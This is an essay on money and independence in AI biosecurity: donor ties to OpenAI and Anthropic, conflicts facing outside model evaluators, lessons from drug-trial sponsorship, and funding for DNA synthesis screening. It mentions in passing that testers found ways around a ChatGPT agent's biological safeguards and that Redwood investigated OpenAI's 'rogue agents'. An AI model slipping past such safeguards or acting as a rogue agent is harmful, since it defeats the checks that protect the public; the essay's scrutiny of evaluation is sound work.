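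Agreeing beforehand on what a result would mean can help prevent this kind of dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters did this for a future repeat of the trial. If AI made participants five times as successful, they would expect roughly twice the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Their risk estimates also moved closer together after they saw the 2025 result and one another's forecasts, which suggests that better evidence can narrow the disagreement.

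### Paying a sceptic

Open Philanthropy lists several individuals, Gryphon Scientific, and an Arizona State University project led by Kathleen Vogel among the recipients of grants from the 2022 call. Vogel is a leading sceptic, and her research on tacit skill is a major source of doubt about whether amateurs could make bioweapons. She later sat on the advisory board of the trial by Hong and colleagues, the largest laboratory test of her argument. The board was consulted on the design and had to authorise publication, which gave her some say in the trial.

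This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not exclude everyone who doubted its view, but the amount of money was small. The grants from that call total about half of one per cent of the $260 million that Coefficient Giving reports for biosecurity, and Vogel's project received only part of that total.

Some researchers, however, would speak to Politico only anonymously. One, quoted in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, requested anonymity to avoid losing funding. This person described no instructions from a donor, and thought people in Washington focused on existential risks because they constantly heard about them.

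Both accounts can be true. Vogel was an established scholar with a university post when she received her grant. A junior analyst whose salary comes from one donor has more to lose, and may stay quiet even if that donor would never punish anyone. This caution harms the field whether or not the fear is justified. But fear of losing a grant is not evidence that anyone has lost one for disagreeing, and a handful of anonymous quotations can't show how common the fear is.

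An outside group could survey everyone who received or applied for a biosecurity grant and promise to publish only totals. It could ask whether they had ever dropped a topic, softened a finding or declined to sign a public letter because of a funder. It should ask the same questions of researchers who rely on government agencies or AI companies, since people are cautious around those funders too.

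### Comparing findings by funder

Researchers could test the charge of biased conclusions more directly by grouping published findings by funder, as medical researchers have done with drug trials. They would gather studies and policy reports on AI and biological risk and remove the names of authors, institutions and funders. Two people would separately rate each document on how much danger it reported and whether its summary matched its data. The researchers would add the funding information after the ratings were complete, distinguishing grants for the study itself from general support for the institution.

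Any test of whether funding shaped conclusions would have to compare similar studies. A study of a 2023 chatbot will usually look more reassuring than one of a 2026 model, and studies have so far found larger effects on computer tasks than on laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. If one donor mainly funded studies of newer models or more skilled users, its grantees would report more danger even if they were unbiased.

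The small number of experiments is a bigger obstacle. If 80% of papers from Open Philanthropy's grantees and half of those with other funders reported a serious increase in risk, researchers would need about 40 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a gap that large. Far fewer controlled trials exist, so the comparison would have to include policy reports, whose citations raters could check as 1a3orn did.

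Individual trials can at least become larger. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a trial comparing an unreleased model with ordinary internet access. Researchers invited more than 7,000 people and were left with 527 usable teams, spread across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

Donors may choose researchers who are already worried, so even a clear gap between the conclusions of researchers with different funders wouldn't show that money had changed anyone's mind. Comparing each researcher's work before and after a first grant would help separate these two explanations. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one would be better still, since the two groups should have started out with similar views. Only Coefficient Giving could make that possible, by giving an outside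 team its confidential list of rejected applicants and the reasons for each decision.

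## Whether risk assessments are independent of AI developers

Groups that test AI models for biological risk usually rely on donors to pay their staff and on developers for access to the models. Either the donors or the developers could influence their judgement. The field's largest donor has also had close ties to two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the formal ties have ended, but many of the people involved still know one another, and some have moved from the donor to a developer.

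### Ties between the donor and the developers

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 gave it a seat on OpenAI's board. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, took the seat to help oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky lived with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

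The grant gave Open Philanthropy no shares, but Moskovitz had another link to OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Coacci (2025) reported in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* that the non-profit vehicle now holding his stake will reinvest the returns. This should stop him and Tuna from profiting personally, but a rise in Anthropic's value could still give them more to donate. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in early 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026, so the stake may now be worth far more than the reported $500 million if the vehicle has kept it.

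Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended large Open Philanthropy grants to RAND, was one of Anthropic's four directors in October 2023. Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in Anthropic. He left the board in May 2024 to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*.

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, a month before President Biden signed the AI order that RAND had advised on. The Trust helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the Trust's rules are meant to keep trustees from having a financial interest in the company. Matheny left the Trust in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a note from Anthropic quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

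| Tie | Began | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | 2017 | Planned to last three years |
| Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board | 2017 | Ended in 2021 |
| Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic | 2021 | Moved into a non-profit vehicle by November 2025 |
| Matheny's place on Anthropic's Trust | September 2023 | Ended in December 2023 |
| Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board | By October 2023 | Ended in May 2024 |
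| Karnofsky's relationship with Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president | Engaged by March 2017 | Married; he has worked at Anthropic since January 2025 |

Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic, whose models Open Philanthropy's grantees assess. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that he went to work on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of powerful models. Carlsmith (2025), who had led Open Philanthropy's work on how much was at stake in AI, described his own move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

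The Trust's rules on financial interests don't make trustees independent of Coefficient Giving. Kanika Bahl, a trustee in 2024, runs Evidence Action, a health charity that has received $200 million from Moskovitz and Tuna. Anthropic later announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded to study dangers from advanced AI. The trustees' role has also become more important. According to Anthropic's *S-1*, its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, the Trust has general authority to elect a majority of the board.

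None of these positions puts Coefficient Giving in charge of a biological test. The bigger problem is that people who share a view of AI pay for outside scrutiny of Anthropic, help govern it and work there, so they could all miss the same mistake. Sella Nevo, who ran RAND's biosecurity centre, told VentureBeat in December 2023 that such overlap was natural because effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety. That also means there were few outsiders to check their work.

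### Who pays for the tests and who controls them

The developer usually decides who tests its model before release, which version they get and how long they have. It can also run an outside group's tests itself. In *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), for example, Anthropic reported results on virology questions and DNA design tasks that SecureBio had helped to create. Readers had to trust that Anthropic had run the tests properly and reported the results in full.

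In other cases SecureBio does the testing and writes its own report, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio charges only some developers. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and the company reviews their planned publications for confidential material and factual errors.

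Some evaluators now have more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. In November OpenAI agreed to similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, none of which specialises in biology. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that the evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

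Donors can fund an evaluator so that it doesn't need the developer's money. Redwood Research, which helped OpenAI analyse the Hugging Face breach, received a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. OpenAI was not Redwood's main source of income, but it still chose the investigators, and they needed its permission to get in.

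Evaluators have very different rules about whose money they accept. In March 2026, METR told Transformer, for the article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, that it took no money from AI companies, their executives or people it worked with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks what models can do, did accept money from developers. Several other AI safety groups had published no policy on gifts from developers' employees. Transformer disclosed in the article that it gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving.

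Anthropic's revised policy requires independent reviewers of its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led the revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer with no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from employees who own them.

### Playing risk down, playing it up and staying silent

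The public record gives some reasons to doubt that evaluators routinely play down dangers to please clients, which is the most familiar worry about their independence. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 had beaten every expert on its virology test. In 2025, Anthropic reported a small trial of its own in which participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon averaged 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stronger protections because it could not rule out a serious increase in risk.

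A company that sells AI to scientists may welcome a high score on an outside group's biology test, because it confirms that the company's model knows a lot about viruses. The company has more to lose from a finding that its safeguards fail, because fixing them could delay a release. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found ways around the biological safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledged these findings and described the fixes the company made before launch.

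An evaluator might also exaggerate danger. Alarming results could help justify the licensing rules that Raji thought would protect large developers, and could also attract grants. In 2023 SecureBio's income from services was less than 0.5% of the contributions it received, so it had a much stronger financial reason to please donors than clients. Its work for governments and developers has grown since then, which may have narrowed the gap.

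Evaluators may also withhold criticism so that a developer will let them test its next model. This bias is hard to detect because outsiders can't see criticism that was never published. Even evaluators that test for free or are funded entirely by donations have this incentive, because the developer controls access to its models.

These pressures don't necessarily cancel out. An evaluator could please everyone who supports it by reporting that a model is dangerous but that its developer has the danger under control. Donors would see a reason to fund more work, and the developer could advertise both a powerful model and a responsible release. Outside checks should therefore concentrate on claims that safeguards work, including how hard the testers tried to break them.

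### What medicine learned about sponsorship

Drug companies have paid for research on their own products for decades, and there are enough trials to measure how the results differ from those of other research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled the evidence from 75 papers. Studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that a treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about two-thirds of sponsored ones would.

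An older review, *Scope and Impact of Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Bekelman, Li and Gross, 2003), found what looks like a much larger effect. It estimated that industry sponsorship multiplied the odds of a conclusion favourable to industry by 3.6. Odds exaggerate the difference when the outcome is common. If half of independent studies were favourable, odds 3.6 times as high would mean that 78% of sponsored studies were. Lundh and colleagues' estimate is probably the better guide because their review was more recent and much larger.

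Neither figure proves that sponsors influenced researchers' conclusions, because companies may choose to test treatments that are already likely to work. But Lundh and colleagues also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their own results, which is harder to explain that way. The sponsored studies were no worse designed by the usual standards, so the bias may come from choices those standards don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative.

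An AI developer could give evaluators an early version of a model, allow them only a few days to test it, or leave out tools that real users will have. The evaluators could then test carefully and still underestimate the danger. Readers of a biological risk report need to know these conditions as much as who paid for the evaluation.

Medical research is less useful for estimating the size of any bias. The closest comparison is with studies of whether a treatment causes harm, where the evidence was weak. Lundh and colleagues estimated that sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results on harms, but the plausible range was 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship could have made reassuring results more or less common. The comparison is also imperfect because a drug company clearly wants its product to look effective and safe, while an AI developer may benefit from a finding that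 its model is good at biology, even if that makes the model look more dangerous.

The medical figures are even weaker evidence about donors. Lundh and colleagues compared industry-sponsored studies with all others, including those funded by charities and governments. They did not test whether a foundation that fears a catastrophe gets more alarming results than one that doesn't.

The best medical evidence on unpublished results comes from antidepressant trials. Companies had to give their trial results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so researchers could compare what the FDA saw with what journals published. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) examined 74 trials. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and all but one of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published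 in a way that made them look positive. As a result, nearly all the published trials appeared to have succeeded.

Nobody can yet make that comparison for biological tests of AI models, because there is no complete public list of them. Developers and evaluators could register each test before it starts, giving the model version, the main measure and a date for publishing at least a summary. Outsiders could then count the registered tests that have no published report.

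### The rule on company shares

Companies do some useful work on AI safety and biosecurity, and a donor can support it by buying shares instead of making a grant. On Open Philanthropy's advice, Good Ventures has for years invested in companies, including one that develops malaria drugs. An investment can bring money back for charity, but it also gives the donor a reason to favour policies that help the company.

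In October 2026 Coefficient Giving committed to giving any shares it receives from investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* explains that the aim is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work credibly independent. Coefficient Giving will donate the shares immediately, so by default neither it nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies.

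Suppose Coefficient Giving invests in a start-up that sells synthesis screening software and also funds groups that campaign for mandatory screening. A law requiring screening could make the start-up much more valuable. Under the rule, the malaria charity would receive the gain, so critics could no longer say that Coefficient Giving had backed the law to increase the value of its own shares.

Coefficient Giving might still benefit indirectly. It has supported the malaria charity for 15 years, so if the shares brought in $20 million, it could reduce its next grant by that much and spend the money on something else. This is probably a small problem. The charity says it could use $4–5 billion in new funding over six years, so Coefficient Giving has little reason to cut its support, and the shares will not produce cash for some time.

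The rule covers shares that Coefficient Giving receives in future. It does not cover two larger interests, the Anthropic investment that Moskovitz made himself in 2021 and the rest of his fortune. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that both Moskovitz and Tallinn were heavily exposed to AI, but gave no figures. A large holding in technology companies might lead a donor to resist rules that would slow the whole industry, even if that donor owned no shares in the company under discussion.

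A rule about shares also doesn't address conflicts of interest arising from marriages, friendships or the prospect of a job at a developer. The rule applies only "by default", so it allows exceptions. Coefficient Giving could make the rule more convincing by publishing each exception and the reason for it.

### Comparing the remedies

Different remedies work against different kinds of bias, and some that reduce pressure from clients do nothing about pressure from donors.

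| Remedy | Playing risk down for a client | Playing risk up for donors or large developers | Staying silent to keep access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Warns readers | Warns readers if donors are listed too | Little help when nothing is published |
| Recusal | Removes a conflicted person but not the fee | Removes a conflicted person but not a shared outlook | Little help |
| Pooled funding, with a neutral body choosing the evaluator | Strong protection | Weak if everyone paying into the pool shares a view | Helps if the pool also guarantees access |
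| Government evaluators | Strong protection against pressure over fees | Some protection, though agencies also want larger budgets | Depends on the power to demand access and publish |
| A right to publish | Some protection | None | Strong protection if redactions are narrow |

#### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosure takes little effort, and it made the 2017 OpenAI grant much easier to judge. But that August, Open Philanthropy stopped routinely publishing its staff's relationships with grantees and removed most earlier disclosures from its website. Staff now disclose these relationships internally. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires people who investigate grants to list relevant family members, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests, and to update the list at least once a year.

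The legal team can then require staff to tell the other people approving the grant about the conflict, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw from the decision. Coefficient Giving also discourages staff from sitting on grantees' boards and bars them from trading shares in certain companies. These rules are sensible, but outsiders can't see how often anyone has had to withdraw. The policy also considers whether another suitable reviewer is available, and a biosecurity team of about eleven people may often struggle to find one. Publishing a yearly count of recusals and independent reviews would show how often these safeguards are used without disclosing anyone's personal relationships.

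#### Pooled funding

AI companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the evaluator. The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories used to hire and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

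Gujarat's reform of pollution audits changed several things at once, so paying auditors from a pooled fund might have achieved less on its own. Inspectors could also compare an auditor's reading with a second one from the same chimney, whereas experts still disagree about how to measure biological risk from AI. But the basic idea would transfer well. A body controlled by neither developers nor one large donor could assign each new model to a qualified group and occasionally ask a second group to repeat the assessment.

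The AI-bio laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was funded through a modest form of pooling, which combined money from industry and donors. This made it harder for one sponsor to steer the result, though a pool of only developers or only worried donors would offer less protection.

#### Government evaluators

A public evaluator doesn't need a fee from the developer or a grant from a foundation. One such evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute, has found serious weaknesses before a release. Berger thinks philanthropy still has to help, partly because the British and American institutes have struggled to keep staff. He added that "you don't necessarily want them [AI companies] regulating themselves", TNW reported.

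Public bodies also recruit from the same small community. Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky in 2017, later served on Anthropic's Trust. He left the Trust in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Leaving was the right way to handle the conflict of interest, but his career shows that moving an assessment into government doesn't automatically bring in people with different views. Governments could partly correct this by hiring more microbiologists and public health specialists from outside AI safety.

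#### A right to publish

Drug companies have often had a say in whether researchers may publish. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda et al., 2016) examined hundreds of trial protocols. Of the protocols that described a publication agreement, 86% gave the company a right to review the manuscript or block it. An evaluator is in a much stronger position if it can publish without the AI developer's approval.

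METR has already used its right to publish to criticise Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted in October that METR had questioned the methods behind the company's risk report. In November METR concluded that the report had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But when METR published its separate estimate of that speed-up, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. As a result, readers could not check much of METR's reasoning.

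Redaction is even harder to avoid in biology, where researchers already withhold details that could help an attacker. A government scientist with security clearance could read the full report and state publicly whether the cuts changed its meaning. The published version could also list how many passages the developer removed, how many the evaluator removed for safety, and how long publication was delayed.

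## Who should pay for screening tools and other shared defences

An AI developer has some reason to pay for tests of its own model. A company that sells DNA has much less reason to pay for good screening, because most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. Respirator stockpiles and early warning of outbreaks have the same problem. Donors have paid to start much of this work, but suppliers will need screening tools for as long as people order DNA.

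### Why suppliers pay too little

Suppose a screening tool costs $1 million to build, and ten DNA suppliers would each gain $0.2 million from having it, perhaps by saving staff time. Together they would gain $2 million, twice what the tool costs. But a supplier that paid for it alone would lose $0.8 million, so none would do so.

The ten suppliers could split the cost at $0.1 million each, and each would gain more than it paid. But each would gain even more if the others paid, because another copy of the software costs almost nothing. A supplier may therefore decline to pay in the hope of getting the tool free, and if enough suppliers do so, nobody builds it.

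A software company could get round this by building the tool itself and selling each supplier a licence for $0.15 million, and some companies do sell screening software. But in the real market, unlike in the example, a supplier may gain almost nothing from screening. In Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), staff of the funder Sentinel Bio note that there is no known case of anyone building a bioweapon from synthetic DNA, and that investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to the company that made it. A supplier that screens is therefore paying to prevent a disaster that people would be unlikely to blame on it.

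The public has far more to gain. The same strategy cites research by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which found that mandatory screening would bring the United Kingdom £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, and a net benefit of £150 million a year for 20 years. Those figures imply annual costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million, mostly from avoiding deaths, illness and economic damage in a pandemic. The result depends heavily on how likely such a pandemic is, which nobody can measure. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also gets much of its money from Coefficient Giving, which supports mandatory screening, so an estimate by the British Treasury would be more convincing.

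Free software doesn't remove all of a supplier's costs. Checking a sequence is now very cheap, but the supplier also has to verify that the customer is a real scientist with a good reason for the order. One study put the cost of this at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI help. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so checking a new customer could add 7–20% to the cost of a first order with a human reviewer, or less than 2% with AI help. In a business with thin margins, an increase of 7–20% is large enough to send customers to a competitor that doesn't check.

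### The main tools and their funders

SecureDNA began in 2019, when life scientists, cryptographers and policy analysts from many countries set out to build a free system that could screen every DNA order. SecureDNA says it aims to recognise hazards without disclosing what it is looking for. The system uses cryptography to compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences, and keeps the customer's design private.

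The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) offers a free, open-source alternative called the Common Mechanism, or commec. NTI (2024) announced IBBIS's launch as an independent organisation that February. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* confirms that its members paid for the launch but doesn't give the amount, which Longterm Wiki puts at $3 million.

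Screening software also needs a standard for which DNA sequences count as dangerous. Governments publish lists of controlled viruses, bacteria and toxins, but a supplier receives a DNA sequence and has to decide whether it poses a risk. IBBIS hosts the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, in which suppliers, software makers and scientists agree on how to classify sequences. By 2026 the consortium had classified more than 1.1 million.

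| Shared defence | Published cost | Who has paid |
|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA | None found | Private donors in the United States, Europe and China; indirect help through SecureBio |
| Common Mechanism | $206,000–$420,500 sought for the next year | Founders Pledge, through its support for IBBIS |
| Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium | $162,500–$539,800 sought for 2027 | Members' fees, Sentinel Bio and Founders Pledge |
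| SecureBio's detection network | Snyder-Beattie puts a national-scale system at under $100 million a year | Open Philanthropy, then the OpenAI Foundation |
| Respirators for American essential workers | Under $500 million for 30 million, by Snyder-Beattie's estimate | Coefficient Giving has funded preparatory work |

The list of SecureDNA's donors comes from Longterm Wiki, which also reports that SecureBio's sequencing network monitors 31 sites. The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million grant is large for this field, but it would pay for only about two months of a system costing $100 million a year.

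Respirators are even further beyond what donors usually spend. Coefficient Giving has supported Blueprint Biosecurity, which develops protective equipment and ways of cleaning indoor air, and ProEquip's work on stockpiles. Blueprint spent about $3.1 million in 2024, less than 1% of the price of Snyder-Beattie's stockpile. In its 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving suggested lobbying governments to buy respirators and asking other philanthropists to support national stockpiles.

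Screening tools cost little by comparison. IBBIS is asking for between $368,500 and $960,300 to run the Common Mechanism and the consortium for another year. Roughly 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, so even the higher sum comes to less than $5,000 each. The industry could easily afford this, but its members have little reason to pay voluntarily.

### Why free tools are fragile

A company can try free software without negotiating a contract, and open code may be easier to trust in countries where American products are unwelcome. According to IBBIS's *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU*, suppliers in the United States, the European Union and China already use the Common Mechanism. The number of users grew by 25% in one recent quarter, and half of the organisations that had newly shown interest were from China.

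However, the growth was from a low base. IBBIS published only percentages, without totals, but its figures are consistent with a rise from 28 interested organisations to 34. Many of those were still considering or testing the software, so Longterm Wiki's figure of 15% adoption among suppliers looks too high. The median time from first contact to adoption is seven months, and every organisation that IBBIS singled out for its progress had met the team in person. IBBIS needed a grant to hire someone for this outreach, and fewer than ten people in the world do such work full-time.

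Someone has to maintain screening software after a supplier installs it. Developers patched their programs after researchers showed that AI protein design tools could weaken screening, and they will have to keep doing so. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, warn that advances over the previous six months may have left many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches. A supplier could still trust a tool in 2027 because it was excellent in 2024, even if it no longer screens reliably.

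The database needs the same attention. IBBIS's *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)* reports that the consortium has funding only until the end of 2026 and would have to slow down without more. One of its three moderators, Tessa Alexanian, who spent several years building the Common Mechanism, joined Sentinel Bio in November to run its DNA security programme. She may achieve more for the field there, but her move shows how much a small project can lose when one person changes jobs.

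Grants don't always pay for upkeep. Sentinel Bio was IBBIS's main new source of money in the year to October 2026, but apart from small contributions to overheads, its grants went to the consortium, policy advocacy and international standards. IBBIS was still looking for money to develop the software.

It is also unclear who would pay when a free tool fails. If a program misses a dangerous order, the supplier is responsible for the sale, and a non-profit with four people working on the software could not cover a large claim. A big supplier may prefer to pay a company that can sign a contract and promise to fix faults within hours. The free tools would then be used mainly by smaller suppliers, which have the least money to contribute.

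Donors can also change their minds for good reasons. Joshua Monrad and his colleagues remain committed to synthesis screening, but say they would give it lower priority if technology made it less effective. Monrad co-founded Sentinel Bio and also advises the OpenAI Foundation on biosecurity, according to Institute for Progress' *Joshua Monrad*. A project that seeks money from both may therefore deal with him at each.

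### Who could pay in the long run

Customers could pay a small screening fee on each DNA order. Monrad and his co-authors compare this with airport security, for which American passengers pay $5.60 per one-way flight. The screening fee would work best if every supplier had to collect it, as every airline must, because scientists could otherwise avoid it by switching suppliers.

Industry dues are a more readily available source of money. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of suppliers that screen voluntarily, had 40 members in ten countries in 2025. According to *Protecting DNA Data Storage* (Diggans, 2025), they share a screening protocol and a database of restricted pathogens. The newer consortium at IBBIS collects a little over $100,000 a year from its members. Those fees would have to rise by about 60% to pay for its minimum plan for 2027, and more than fivefold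 for the full plan.

To encourage members to pay, Sentinel Bio has offered to match industry contributions up to $175,000, and IBBIS had claimed more than 80% of the matching money by October. Matching is a sensible way to begin, because the donor pays more only when companies do. Relying on dues is risky, because suppliers would be paying for the rules that decide which of their orders need extra checks, and software makers would be paying for the tests their own products must pass. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulation, among the main challenges for screening policy. Independent scientists already advise the consortium without paying fees. They would need a real say in its decisions if companies provided most of the money.

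Government contracts suit work that protects people who could never all be charged for it. A city that sequences its sewage may warn the whole world of an outbreak, so it makes more sense for a national government to pay than for the city's water company to. Contracts can also set deadlines for updates. For screening software, funding from a single government could discourage use abroad, since a Chinese DNA supplier might hesitate to send its orders through a tool that the US government controls. Several governments could instead pay an international body such as IBBIS.

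An endowment would remove the need to raise money for a tool every year. One of about $24 million would cover IBBIS's higher combined request if it could safely spend 4% of its value each year. A large donor could afford that, since it is roughly a sixth of what Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team had directed in 2026 by September. But an endowment would keep funding the tool even if screening stopped working well, and suppliers would never have to contribute. It makes more sense for the shared database, which any screening program could use, than for one piece of software.

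A government could also require power and water companies to hold enough respirators for their essential staff, just as it can require them to keep emergency generators. In Snyder-Beattie's plan, respirators cost under $17 each, so a company with 10,000 essential workers would spend less than $170,000 to buy one for each of them, and could spread the cost across its customers' bills. Philanthropists could still pay for tests of how well the respirators work after years in storage.

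Some work has no regular funder, such as securing benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a customer's own laboratory. Their makers could build in screening now for much less than it would cost to add it to thousands of machines later. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody working full-time on securing these machines, although they would like to fund someone.

### What the new rules would pay for

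The White House replaced the 2024 screening framework on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline. Anyone who receives federal money for life science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. The rules take effect in stages, ending in October 2027. Suppliers must check customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters with a tool that NIST, the federal measurement agency, has verified.

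The old framework let suppliers declare for themselves that they screened. Under the new one, NIST will test screening tools and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A laboratory that breaks the rules could lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. These penalties give universities a strong reason to insist on suppliers with dependable screening.

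Rules like this can create paying customers for screening tools even outside the country that makes the rules. Monrad and his co-authors spoke to a German supplier that had started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants under the weaker 2024 framework. One supplier is weak evidence, but Hopkins also expects access to the American market to spread screening abroad.

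The policy still doesn't cover a large part of the market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals don't have to use approved suppliers. A supplier that sells only to them can still save money by not screening. Bipartisan bills in both houses of Congress would go further, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one law covering every supplier. Some DNA makers want this too, and their leaders signed the June letter to Congress, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). As in the example of the ten suppliers, a company may be happy to pay for screening if its competitors have to pay too.

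A law would also give investors more confidence. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argued that policy changes between administrations could weaken the market for screening tools. A company that spends two years building a tool needs to believe that suppliers will still have to use it when it is ready.

Public money for running the system is less certain. NIST has to write standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test approved tools for weaknesses, but only "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move to verified screening but said NIST had a lot to do in a short time without assured money, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, a co-founder of SecureBio, expected a heavy workload for universities' biosafety officers, so universities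 will bear some of the cost even if they get no extra money.

The EU's proposed Biotech Act mostly loosens regulation but includes synthesis screening as a security measure, and IBBIS expected it to bring in requirements in early 2027. An EU-wide rule would create demand for screening among suppliers that have no American customers. About 11% of companies that make gene-length DNA are in the EU, compared with 25% in the United States and 33% in China. Britain has named mandatory screening as a priority. Until it passes a law, British suppliers that screen will compete with others that don't, and the free tools will matter more there.

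Mandates may bring in little money for a free tool. If a thousand more laboratories need screened DNA, commercial screening companies can sell more licences, but the Common Mechanism only gets more users asking for help. Under the American policy, verified screeners will also have to report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI, which adds work for their operators. IBBIS could keep the software free and charge large suppliers for support, or governments could pay it to maintain a basic tool for small suppliers.

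### Whether donors let others off the hook

Companies profit from selling DNA, and governments have a duty to protect the public. Critics can fairly object that neither has much reason to pay for screening while a foundation is willing to. The small sums strengthen this objection, because the industry could keep both IBBIS projects running for less than $5,000 a company and so doesn't seem to need charity.

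Donors reply that someone has to show a defence works before a government will require it or pay for it. A legislator is more likely to support mandatory screening if small suppliers can already get the software free, because those suppliers can't argue that buying it would ruin them. The mandate should then create lasting demand. The history of the Common Mechanism and its related consortium offers some support for each side.

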